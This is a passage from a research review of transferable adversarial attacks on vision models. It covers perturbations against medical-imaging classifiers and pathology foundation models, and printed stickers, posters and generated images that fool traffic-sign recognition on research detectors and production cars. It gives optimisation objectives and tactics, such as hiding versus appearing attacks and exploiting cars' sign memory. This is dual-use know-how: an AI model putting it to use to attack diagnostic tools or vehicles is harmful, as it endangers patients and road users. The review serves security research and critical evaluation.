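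A high error rate before the attack can make an ineffective attack look powerful. Let e be the share of images that the target misclassifies without an attack, and s the share of its correct answers that the attack changes. If wrong answers stay wrong, the reported success rate is

$$e + (1 - e)\,s$$

In this invented example, two models are each tested on 1,000 images, and the same attack changes 20% of each model's correct answers.

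| | Trained for the diagnosis | Not trained for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 100 | 900 |
| Correct answers changed | 180 of 900 | 20 of 100 |
| Wrong after the attack | 280 | 920 |
| Reported success rate | 28% | 92% |

An untrained model can easily have an error rate this high. Random guesses among the nine tissue types in one of the datasets would be wrong 89% of the time.

The study's results suggest that errors the models made before the attack account for much of the reported success. Increasing ε from 2/255 to 32/255 raised the average transfer rate only from 75.5% to 79.0% among convolutional networks, and the rate among transformers stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%. The researchers conclude that success depends little on perturbation size. More likely, most of the answers were already wrong, since larger perturbations do more damage in other studies. The 100% rate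 on chest X-rays is what one would expect from transformers that misclassified every X-ray before the attack.

White-box attacks on the convolutional networks had a higher success rate, 93% to 94%, so the attacks did have some effect. The study also reports a 92.3% success rate for transferred perturbations built on several networks at once. But that attack used every network in the family as a surrogate and combined their gradients, so it seems to have included the target's own gradients, which would make it a white-box attack.

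The researchers recommend reporting visual similarity and perturbation size alongside the success rate. That would help readers compare attacks, but adding the error rate on unaltered images would be more useful.

### Changing only the lesion

A perturbation spread over a whole medical image also changes healthy tissue and background, where tamper-detection software may find it. *LatAtk* (2025) confines the perturbation to the lesion. A segmentation network outlines the lesion, and a generator network then produces a perturbation inside the outline. The researchers trained the generator to cause a wrong answer on the surrogate, shift the areas of the image that most influence the surrogate's answer, and preserve the image's fine texture. They expected shifting those areas to help the attack transfer because different networks rely on similar parts of a lesion.

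They tested the method on four convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then trained to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion or five grades of diabetic retinopathy. Averaging their results over the twelve pairs of different networks gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Attack | Skin | Retina |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 19.0 | 78.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 23.5 | 80.2 |
| Momentum | 35.4 | 73.2 |
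| SMIA, an earlier medical attack | 20.1 | 84.2 |
| LatAtk | 56.9 | 90.0 |

LatAtk outperformed the other attacks by a wide margin on skin images and by a smaller one on retinal photographs, where even the one-step attack usually worked. The success rates again include mistakes that the target would have made without an attack. Unlike the networks in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, these networks had learned the task, and they misclassified only 9% to 13% of the unaltered skin images and 13% to 18% of the unaltered retinal photographs. Such errors could still account for more than half of the one-step attack's 19.0% success rate on skin images.

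The table above omits a sixth attack, a momentum method that also averages gradients around the image, because its results appear to contain a mistake. Its success rate on ResNet-50 was 57.81% whether the researchers built the perturbation on VGG-16, DenseNet or Inception-v3. Three different surrogates should not give the same result to two decimal places, and the pattern recurs with other targets.

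Other details make it hard to judge how noticeable the attack would be. The paper gives the perturbation limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, which would mean about 2.5 or 25 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The researchers also trained the segmentation network only on outlines of skin lesions. Diabetic retinopathy causes small bleeds scattered across the retina, so it is unclear what the network outlined in the retinal images.

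The researchers also trained the classifiers to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, the distinction that would matter to the fraudulent dermatologist described by Finlayson and colleagues. On this task, LatAtk's average success rate fell to 38%, compared with 34% for projected gradient descent. Confining the perturbation may make it harder to detect, but it barely improved transfer here. The researchers did not test a transformer.

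### One base model under many products

Since Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommended transformers, pathology researchers have adopted them widely, usually as base models, also called foundation models. A base model's developer trains a large network on huge numbers of slides, mostly without diagnostic labels. Other developers then train a much smaller model to make a diagnosis from the base model's features, the lists of numbers it computes from each image. They may leave the base model's weights unchanged (frozen) or train them further (fine-tuning).

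Developers often reuse the same few base models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten pathology base models and renames two of the resulting models Phaet and Mascaret. A buyer who sees only a product's name might not know which base model it contains. The fine-tuning is meant to reduce the effect of differences between hospitals and scanners, not to resist attacks.

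In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked such base models with a universal perturbation. Like Arakelyan and colleagues with everyday photographs, they tried to distort the features as much as possible, but they optimised a single pattern for all images. This took 900 tissue images and about 13 minutes on one graphics card. The pattern could change each pixel value by up to 20 levels out of 255. To reduce overfitting to the surrogate, they randomly hid parts of the pattern and left out some attention calculations when computing gradients.

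The researchers trained a simple classifier on the features from each of seven public vision transformers to distinguish nine types of tissue in bowel-cancer slides. They then took test images from other patients and added the pattern, which they had built using only the base model UNI2-h. The table shows the accuracy for three of the seven transformers.

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
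| UNI2-h (surrogate) | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath come from different developers than UNI2-h, so the pattern transferred between separately trained base models. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned similar ways of representing tissue. The way transformers divide an image into patches probably also contributed, because the pattern contains a visible grid that follows the patches.

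UNI2-h's fall to 12.27% is the most relevant result for products that share a base model. The attack was white-box because the attacker had UNI2-h's weights, but those weights are public, and the attack did not use the classifier that gave the final answer. Someone attacking a private product built on a frozen copy of UNI2-h would be in the same position, and the product's secret part would offer little protection because it would receive ruined features.

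The pattern lowered accuracy less on other kinds of tissue, by about 20% on images of six types of cancer from a separate collection. Building the pattern on several base models made its effect on other models stronger and more even, but weakened it on each model used to build it. An attacker who knows which base model a product uses would therefore do better to build the pattern on that model alone.

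A real product would also process the slide in ways that the experiment left out. Wang and colleagues added the pattern to image patches already cut to the right size, but an attacker who alters a whole slide may not know where the product will cut it. Many products also combine thousands of patches into one diagnosis. Wang and colleagues expect damaged features to spoil that diagnosis too, but they did not test this. They did not attack a commercial product either, so their claim to have shown that proprietary and perhaps FDA-regulated systems "can be compromised" goes further than their evidence.

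Fine-tuning might stop adversarial examples made on a base model from transferring to a product built on it. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, using the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model for outlining objects that other developers have adapted to medical scans. Developers usually fine-tune its image encoder, which computes features, and train the smaller parts from scratch. This changes the gradients, so an attack that simply follows the public model's gradient deviates from the best direction for attacking the private model.

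Xia and colleagues use two methods to compensate for not knowing how fine-tuning changed the private model. Before the attack, they use ordinary images to find a universal perturbation that disrupts the public encoder, hoping that it exploits a weakness that survives fine-tuning. They then use this perturbation as the starting point for each new image. During the attack, they add noise to the gradient calculation to imitate the changes from fine-tuning. They report that the attack misled several fine-tuned models without access to the models' training data or knowledge of their tasks.

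*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) reports that perturbations built on one version of SAM reduced the accuracy of several variants. When the researchers uploaded a few altered images to SAM's online service, however, the attack worked less well than on the models they had tested themselves. They suspect that the service preprocesses images or has some other countermeasure. They picked the images by hand and none was medical, but the result shows that a product may not have every weakness of the model it uses.

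A base model may also resist perturbations built on unrelated networks. Malik and colleagues found that their perturbations reduced the accuracy of SAM-Med3D, a version of SAM trained on many medical scans, less than that of models trained on a single dataset. They attribute this to the larger training set. The result does not cover attacks that use SAM-Med3D itself as the surrogate, which are the ones that matter for products built on it.

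Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, could have the same problem. If a medical vision-language model relies on a public image encoder, a perturbation that corrupts the encoder's features would also corrupt the input to the part that generates the answer. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of an attack on a vision-language model for pathology, but they tested only image models themselves.

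Shared base models also weaken the protection a hospital might expect from a second product. Suppose two products each err on 10% of attacked images. If their errors are independent, both will err on about 1%. If they share a base model and fail on the same images, which engineers call a common-cause failure, both will err on the full 10%, and their agreement may make the wrong answer look more reliable.

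A shared base model could also pass on resistance to adversarial examples. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) used adversarial examples to train models that analyze tissue images. Transferred perturbations then reduced the models' performance by about 3–4%, compared with 25–30% for models trained by another method. If the developer of a base model trained it this way, products that kept its weights frozen might gain some of the same resistance without each company repeating the training.

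## Printed road signs against a production car

In 2017 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether a perturbation on a printed road sign could keep working as a car approached and its camera's distance and angle to the sign changed.

### The case against printed attacks

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that it could not. They photographed stop signs and built perturbations to hide them from YOLO, a public object detector. A detector draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels it, whereas a classifier only labels the picture it is given. They printed 100 cropped signs on A4 paper, along with three altered versions of each, and photographed the prints from two distances. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The table gives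 the share of prints that YOLO detected as stop signs.

| Printed sign | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| 20-step attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an older optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

The 20-step attack more than halved the detection rate at close range but had almost no effect from farther away. Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In the one case they describe, it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a car could take a majority vote over its recent frames. Since the perturbations were weakest from a distance, the car would have collected many correct frames before it came close enough for the attack to work.

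The comparison at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, leaving few detections for the perturbations to prevent. However, one-step perturbations made using a separate traffic-sign classifier were still effective at the greater distance, reducing the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues think these patterns remained visible from farther away because they were coarser.

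None of the attacks accounted for distance or angle when computing the perturbation. Lu and colleagues recognised this and left open whether an attacker could build a perturbation that works from most viewpoints.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye (2017) responded within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post published by OpenAI. He confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. He had perturbed a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, and enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right label. But when he optimised the perturbation over many randomly resized, rotated and shifted copies of the picture, it still fooled the classifier on new random copies.

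Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this method expectation over transformation. For a target label y\*, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\,L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y^{*}\big) + \lambda\, d\big(t(x+\delta),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

T is a collection of possible changes between the object and the model's input, such as a new distance, a rotation or dimmer light, and t is one change drawn from it at random. L is the loss for the target label. d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same change, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. The attacker cannot calculate the average exactly, so each step draws a new batch of random views and uses their average gradient.

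Averaging the loss over viewpoints penalises a perturbation that works from only one. Suppose one perturbation gives the target label a probability of 99% in one view and 1% in nine others, and another gives it 60% in all ten. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, the average is 4.15 for the first and 0.51 for the second, so the optimisation favours the second. Input variation, which makes perturbations transfer better between networks, relies on the same kind of averaging.

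Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. On average, Inception-v3 gave the target label in 96.4% of random views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a perturbed surface, which the network labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only two. A printed baseball received its target label, espresso, in 59 photographs. A wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation. These results counter Lu and colleagues' objection about viewpoints, but they do not measure transfer, because Athalye and colleagues computed all of the perturbations with the gradients of the network they attacked.

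### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied a similar optimisation to road signs. They averaged the loss over simulated changes and real photographs of a sign taken from different positions, because simulation alone might miss some physical effects. They also confined the perturbation to a few patches that resemble graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

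Their best-known attack put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of US road signs labeled it a 45 mph speed-limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle that they tested. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The classifier gave the target label in 84.8% of these frames, enough to win the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed as a safeguard. Stickers built for a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

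These were white-box attacks too, and Eykholt and colleagues call the black-box case an open question. They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it, as in the images used for the optimisation. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the target label only 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the other.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (October 2017) challenged the use of cropped images in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two public detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the altered signs, and both detected them about as well as real signs. They argued that cropping tightly and resizing to a standard 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are often off-centre, which shifts the pattern inside the box.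 It also uses the sign's surroundings. They added that a car needs a classifier for neatly cropped signs only as part of a detector.

That is a fair criticism of the stickers as a threat to cars. But Eykholt and colleagues had built the stickers for small classifiers of road signs, so Lu and colleagues were in effect testing whether the stickers transferred to detectors with a different design and different training data, and they did not. This result does not show how detectors would respond to a pattern designed for them. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

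### Signs that detectors miss

Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, the same sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), produced patterns that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Some of the patterns were physical, but they needed large perturbations. *ShapeShifter* (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN and presented the first robust targeted attack on it.

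Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) also measured transfer in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They attacked YOLO v2 with a hiding attack, which makes a detector miss an object that is there. YOLO v2 divides an image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, for a total of 1,805. Hiding a stop sign requires lowering its probability below the detection threshold in every box, so the researchers minimised the highest of these probabilities. They also varied the sign's simulated size and position, since a sign moves across the grid as the car approaches.

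One attack used a poster that covers the whole sign, and another used a set of stickers that covers part of it. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Altered sign | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 (surrogate) | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 (surrogate) | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster | Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% |

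In the laboratory, the poster fooled Faster R-CNN as often as YOLO v2, but outdoors it fooled Faster R-CNN only a little over half as often as YOLO v2. Faster R-CNN still found the sign in about 60% of outdoor frames, so a car that took a majority vote over the whole approach would have recognised it. An indoor success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a printed sign will transfer on a road. The researchers also reported early results for an appearing attack, in which stickers make a detector find a stop sign that does not exist.

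Lu and colleagues were right that ordinary perturbations seldom survive changes of viewpoint and that fooling a classifier is not the same as fooling a detector. The later experiments refuted the stronger suggestion that physical patterns might be unable to fool detectors at all. But the patterns in those experiments were visible, and nobody had yet tried them on a production car's software.

### Transfer in drive-by tests

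Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, tested transfer on the road with their own recognition system. The system finds circular shapes in each video frame, then labels them with a small neural network trained on German traffic signs. For the transfer test, the researchers built the perturbations on one network and swapped in another of a different design.

The researchers altered real traffic signs, company logos and blank coloured discs so that the system would read each as a traffic sign of their choice. On the discs, the optimisation could draw a shape or text. For each kind of object, they chose two examples that had consistently fooled the surrogate under simulated changes of view and brightness. They printed these 30 inches wide, mounted them on a pole, and drove towards them from 25 metres away at about 16 kilometres per hour. The success rate is the share of frames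 with the chosen wrong label, out of those in which the first stage found the sign.

The table compares these drives with a transfer test on a much larger set of digital images.

| Altered object | Surrogate, on the road (average of two signs) | Second network, on the road (better sign only) | Second network, digital images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | 92.82% | 96.68% | 7.14% |
| Logo | 52.50% | 32.73% | 14.28% |
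| Coloured disc | 96.51% | 97.71% | 3.33% |

Sitawarin and colleagues emphasise the black-box rates above 90%, but each rate comes from a single sign. Only 3% to 14% of the digital images, which include both weak and strong examples, transferred. Logos transferred best in digital form and worst on the road, so the road results probably reflect the particular signs more than the three kinds of object.

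A real attacker could also do some of this selection by running simulations on a surrogate and printing only the most promising signs. Reporting the better of two signs is harder to justify, and the researchers say this is why the rates were higher on the second network than on the surrogate. If they chose the better sign by its performance on the second network, an attacker could not make the same choice without testing on that network.

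Other conditions also favoured the attack. Both networks had learned from the same images, and the stage that finds circular shapes stayed the same. The researchers ran the second network on the videos they had already recorded, not on a new drive. The altered sign was one speed limit disguised as another, which they suggest may have made it easier to misread. Their claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the system is therefore too strong, at least for this experiment.

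### From candidate signs to a real car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, tested a production car. They had no access to the weights or design of its sign classifier, so they relied on transfer.

The researchers trained surrogate networks on German speed-limit signs and used them to build adversarial signs that a person would still read correctly. They then checked whether signs built on one network also fooled a second. This test gives an attacker some evidence about transfer without using the car, but only if the second network resembles the car's classifier in the ways that affect transfer. Even between two of the researchers' own networks, one taking images 32 pixels wide and the other 128, adversarial signs transferred in only one direction.

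The researchers screened about 1,500 candidate signs and kept about 100. They printed signs from this group and drove past them. To record what the car recognised, they read the messages on its CAN bus, the internal network that connects its electronic units. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car.

That is a high rate for a transfer attack on an unknown system, but it applies only to the signs that passed the screening, about 7% of the candidates. If the printed signs were typical of that group, roughly 40 of the original 1,500, or less than 3%, would have fooled the car. The 40% rate is still more relevant to an attacker, who can reject weak candidates on a computer with little effort and without alerting anyone.

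The paper's text gives the 40% figure but not the number of signs or passes it is based on. If 4 of 10 signs had worked, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. With 40 of 100, the range would be about 30% to 50%. Repeated passes with the same sign would add less information than new signs, since a sign that works once is likely to work again.

The drives showed the researchers which signs worked on this car. An attacker could likewise test signs on a car of the same model and put up only one that worked, which would probably succeed more than 40% of the time. This would be closer to a slow query attack than to a pure transfer attack.

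### What the car got wrong

The car's sign-recognition system showed the driver the wrong speed limit. This is closer to a system-level success than a wrong label from a laboratory network, because the attack had to work through the car's own camera, detector and any checks across frames. But the researchers did not show that the car braked or accelerated, which would depend on how its other software used the speed limit. A driver who looks at the sign can also see that the displayed number is wrong.

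The researchers also counted a one-minute freeze as a success, so the 40% may include signs that the car never read as a different speed limit. A false limit could mislead a driver who trusts the display, while a freeze mainly makes the feature unreliable for a short time.

Speed-limit signs may also be easier to attack than a stop sign. German speed-limit signs have the same shape and red ring and differ only in the number, so an attacker needs to change which number the classifier outputs but can leave intact everything that helps the car find the sign. Success on speed-limit signs is therefore weak evidence that a similar attack could hide a stop sign from the same car.

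A commercial interest may also have influenced the work. The researchers worked in Harman's automotive security business, which benefits if carmakers believe their vehicles need protection. That is no reason to reject the measurements, but independent replication would make them more convincing, especially because the evidence comes from one car.

An attacker may not need an adversarial example for the same effect. *MobilBye* (2019) describes a drone that projected an ordinary picture of a traffic sign onto a moving car. Mobileye, a commercial driver-assistance system, classified it as a real sign. A convincing fake sign, like the forged CT scans, can be made without a surrogate model.

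The adversarial sign's one advantage over a projection is that people nearby see only the correct speed limit, perhaps with some odd colouring. Sitawarin and colleagues got the same advantage in another way, by covering prints with a sheet of small lenses so that each showed one traffic sign from the height of a driver's eyes and a different one from the height of a camera. Their system identified whichever sign was visible from the camera's position. They tested this only indoors, from three heights, and it would work on the road only if the camera and the driver's eyes stayed at suitably different angles to the sign. But the attacker needs no knowledge of the car's recognition model, so the attack does not depend on a perturbation transferring to it.

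It is uncertain whether the Harman signs would have fooled other cars. Carmakers use different cameras and software, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that attacks that always worked on one commercial function often failed on others.

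## Sign recognition tested on four commercial car models

The Harman drives used one car and signs that the researchers had already screened on their own networks. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Ningfei Wang, Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks targeted stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs.

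### The three attacks

The oldest attack, RP2, is the sticker and poster method of Eykholt and colleagues. Its stickers transferred poorly. Those built on YOLO v2 fooled Faster R-CNN only 18.9% of the time, according to *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018).

Zhao and colleagues' own attack, which other researchers call SIB after the paper's title, also interferes with the detector's hidden layers. These layers compute features of the sign, such as edges and shapes, before the final layer decides what the object is. The attacker looks for the perturbation that minimises

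$$\alpha\, C + \beta\, p + \frac{c}{\sum |v - v'|^2}$$

C is the detector's confidence that an object is at the sign's position, and p is the probability it assigns to "stop sign". The lists v and v′ describe the hidden-layer features of the original and the altered sign, so the last term shrinks as the two sets of features move apart. The constants α, β and c set the weight of each term. The researchers expected that a pattern that disrupts the early features would keep working across changes of distance and angle better than one that only affects the final output.

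They also placed the simulated sign in realistic street scenes, because detectors learn an object's usual surroundings along with the object. Using these scenes instead of random backgrounds raised the success rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53% of video frames, and adding the hidden-layer term raised it to 60%. The finished stickers cover 20–25% of the sign. Outdoors, stickers built on Faster R-CNN fooled four other detectors in 58% to 78% of frames, while those built on YOLO v3 fooled them in 9% to 46%.

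Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe the third attack, FTE, in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built it on YOLO v5 and added blur and low resolution to the usual simulated changes of view, to imitate a camera in a moving car. When they drove towards the altered sign at 20 to 30 km/h, YOLO v5 missed it in 96.48% of 824 frames. Four other research detectors missed it in 71% to 98% of frames. Those detectors were trained on the same traffic-sign dataset as YOLO v5, which makes transfer easier. Two of them were also poor at detecting small objects, so they might have missed some distant signs even without an attack.

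Jia and colleagues also tried their attack on a production car, a 2021 model that recognises only speed-limit signs and shows the limit on its screen after passing the sign. When the car passed their altered 40 sign, it did not show the limit. They call this potentially life-threatening, but a missing number on a screen is weak evidence for that. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they ran this test only once.

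### Two successes in thirty combinations

Researchers rebuilt each of the three attacks on two public detectors, which gave them six versions. The four cars had five sign-reading functions in total, because not every car reads both kinds of sign. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of version and function, driving past the altered sign three times at 5 mph for each.

The attack failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs for the other two. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and one of them used SIB with a YOLO detector as the surrogate. Based on Zhao and colleagues' results, Faster R-CNN would have seemed the better surrogate, since their Faster R-CNN stickers transferred much better to other research detectors than their YOLO stickers did.

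Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 failed runs. If each attack had worked 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, the chance of 84 failures would be about 1.3%. A few of the attacks may work occasionally, but most probably have very low success rates on these cars.

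All six successful runs came from two combinations of pattern and car, and every run of those two combinations succeeded. If six successes had been spread at random among the 90 runs, the chance of this would be less than one in a million. Success therefore seems to depend on the match between the pattern and the car, and hardly at all on luck during the drive. An attacker who found a pattern that worked on one car could expect it to keep working on other cars of the same model with the same software.

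The overall success rate is 2 out of 30, or 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6%, but they counted video frames, while the tests on cars counted whole drives past a sign. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 51.6% of frames, and a car needs to detect the sign in only one of ten independent frames to recognise it. The attack would then succeed on about 0.1% of drives, even if it transferred to the car perfectly. If the attack instead hid the sign in either every frame of a drive or none, it would succeed on 51.6% of drives. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% therefore does not measure the share of attacks that failed to transfer.

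### Signs kept in memory

A car may need to detect a sign only once because it can store the sign. The researchers let each car detect a sign and then hid it. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had driven past its position, even when it stayed hidden for 60 seconds. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. The design is sensible for ordinary driving because a passing lorry may block the camera's view of a sign that still applies.

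The memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed every time, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory. An appearing attack has to succeed only once:

$$P(\text{hiding}) = p^{\,n} \qquad\qquad P(\text{appearing}) = 1 - (1-p)^{n}$$

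With ten chances, the probabilities for a whole drive are as follows.

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

A hiding attack that works at 90% of moments therefore fails on about two drives out of three, while an appearing attack that works at only 10% of moments succeeds on about two out of three. The majority vote over recent frames that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017 would be a much weaker defence against hiding, because an attack that succeeds in 60% of frames would usually get a majority.

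To account for the memory, the researchers defined a system-level success measure for each kind of attack, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing, and rescored earlier attacks. On the project page for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they report that appearing attacks can be more successful than hiding attacks by 93.8 percentage points or more, and that the usual measures, which cover the model alone, can be off by about 50 points. In the simple model above, five attempts are enough to produce differences this large. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, hiding succeeds on 3.1% of drives and appearing on 96.9%, a difference of 93.8 points, and both are about 47 points from the 50% rate.

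The same arithmetic changes how to read the results of Jia and colleagues. They concluded that their hiding attack transferred better than their appearing attack, which is correct if one counts frames. The table shows what each of their success rates for patterns built on YOLO v5 would mean for a drive with ten independent chances.

| Detector | Hiding, per frame | Appearing, per frame | Hiding, per drive | Appearing, per drive |
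|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.02% | 54.73% | 60% | almost 100% |
| SSD | 95.40% | 28.23% | 62% | 96% |
| RetinaNet | 71.02% | 11.94% | 3% | 72% |
| CenterNet | 97.64% | 19.65% | 79% | 89% |

On all four detectors, the appearing attack goes from the less successful attack to the more successful one. The change is greatest on RetinaNet, which the appearing attack fooled in only about one frame in eight.

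These percentages are illustrations, because successive frames of the same sign are not independent. A pattern that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, because the car has moved only a little. Hiding a sign is therefore easier than the formula predicts, and making a false one appear is harder. The success rate also changes as the car approaches. Zhao and colleagues' stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v3 in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the model detects the sign more reliably up close. With three independent chances in each range, the sign would stay hidden throughout on only 24% of drives. Their appearing attack was strongest at close range, and it needs to succeed on only one stretch of the approach.

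These success rates also depend on how many detections a car requires before it stores a sign. Because detectors make mistakes, a manufacturer might require more than one. If the car stores a sign only after detecting it at two moments in a row, the hiding attack with p = 0.9 and ten chances succeeds on about 92% of drives instead of 35%. The appearing attack with the same p still succeeds almost every time. Appearing attacks therefore keep their advantage, but its size depends on a storage rule that outsiders do not know.

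### Transfer or memory

The memory is a plausible reason for the attacks' many failures, but the cars that had it were not consistently the ones that resisted. All six versions of the attacks failed on the one car without the memory, and the car that two versions fooled had it. The failures on the car without the memory must have another cause. Most likely, the patterns did not transfer to its detector, although the car could also have used another check that the researchers could not see.

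Both successes are remarkable because, to succeed three times against a car that stores signs, a pattern has to keep the sign hidden for almost the whole approach. If the car makes ten independent attempts to detect the sign per drive, a pattern that hides the sign from 90% of them would succeed on three drives in a row only about 4% of the time. It would need to hide the sign from nearly 98% of them to have an even chance. The patterns must therefore have transferred to this car very well, unless the car needs several detections to store a sign or looks for signs only over a short stretch of road.

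For the other two cars, an outside observer cannot tell whether the patterns had no effect on the detector or hid the sign for most of the approach and then failed once. The difference matters for security because a somewhat better pattern could succeed if the current one fails at only a few moments, but an attacker has little to improve if the pattern never affects the detector. Distinguishing the two cases would require the detector's output for each frame, which the cars do not show to the driver.

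The test conditions may also have affected the result. All the drives took place on one rooftop in sunshine. Over the last 25 metres before a sign, a camera that records 30 frames a second takes about 335 pictures at 5 mph and about 67 at 25 mph. The slow approach gave the cars more chances to detect the sign, so the hiding attacks might do better at normal speeds. But pictures taken at higher speeds are blurrier, which can weaken a fine pattern, so the effect of speed is uncertain.

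It is also uncertain whether the rebuilt attacks were as strong as the originals. If they were weaker, some of the 28 failures would be due to the rebuilding rather than the cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on appearing attacks, reports that SIB had no official source code. Its researchers also tried to reproduce FTE but found that the original paper omitted details they needed for a fair comparison, such as the range of simulated transformations. Two of them, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, had also worked on the four-car test.

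The researchers informed the manufacturers, but the paper includes no reply from them. It also does not match the results to car names, which protects drivers of the vulnerable model but prevents other groups from repeating the test on the same car. Owners cannot find out whether their car has the weakness or whether a software update has removed it.

### An appearing attack on two more cars

If a memory for signs makes appearing attacks easier, these attacks should do much better on production cars than the three hiding attacks did. Ma and colleagues tested an appearing attack, DiffSign, on the sign recognition of two cars from unnamed leading brands. They drove each car past the pattern ten times in each scenario, with the pattern in front of the car or to the side. A researcher in the back seat checked whether the displays showed the sign the pattern was meant to imitate, either a 5 km/h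 speed limit or a warning of children crossing. After each pass, they moved the car away and made sure its memory held no sign that could affect the next one. The attack succeeded on 97% of passes.

DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description. The attack adjusts the generation until a surrogate detector, YOLO v5, finds the chosen sign in the picture. The optimisation also discourages features that would let people recognise the sign, such as the word "STOP". The picture is meant to look like an advertisement or graffiti. When the researchers asked 121 people whether an image contained a real stop sign, 21% said yes for a DiffSign image and 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the DiffSign image was likely to appear in daily life, so many people would probably find it odd.

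The patterns also transferred well between research detectors. In outdoor tests at up to 30 metres, a pattern imitating a stop sign fooled six detectors other than the surrogate in 64% to 100% of frames. In a digital comparison, appearing patterns supplied by Zhao and colleagues fooled those researchers' own surrogate, YOLO v3, in 98.6% of images, but seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20.4%. The result for Mask R-CNN was 6.7%, although Zhao and colleagues had reported 56.2% in their outdoor videos. Test conditions may explain at least part of the difference, because the digital test used small images in which the pattern was 60 to 150 pixels wide.

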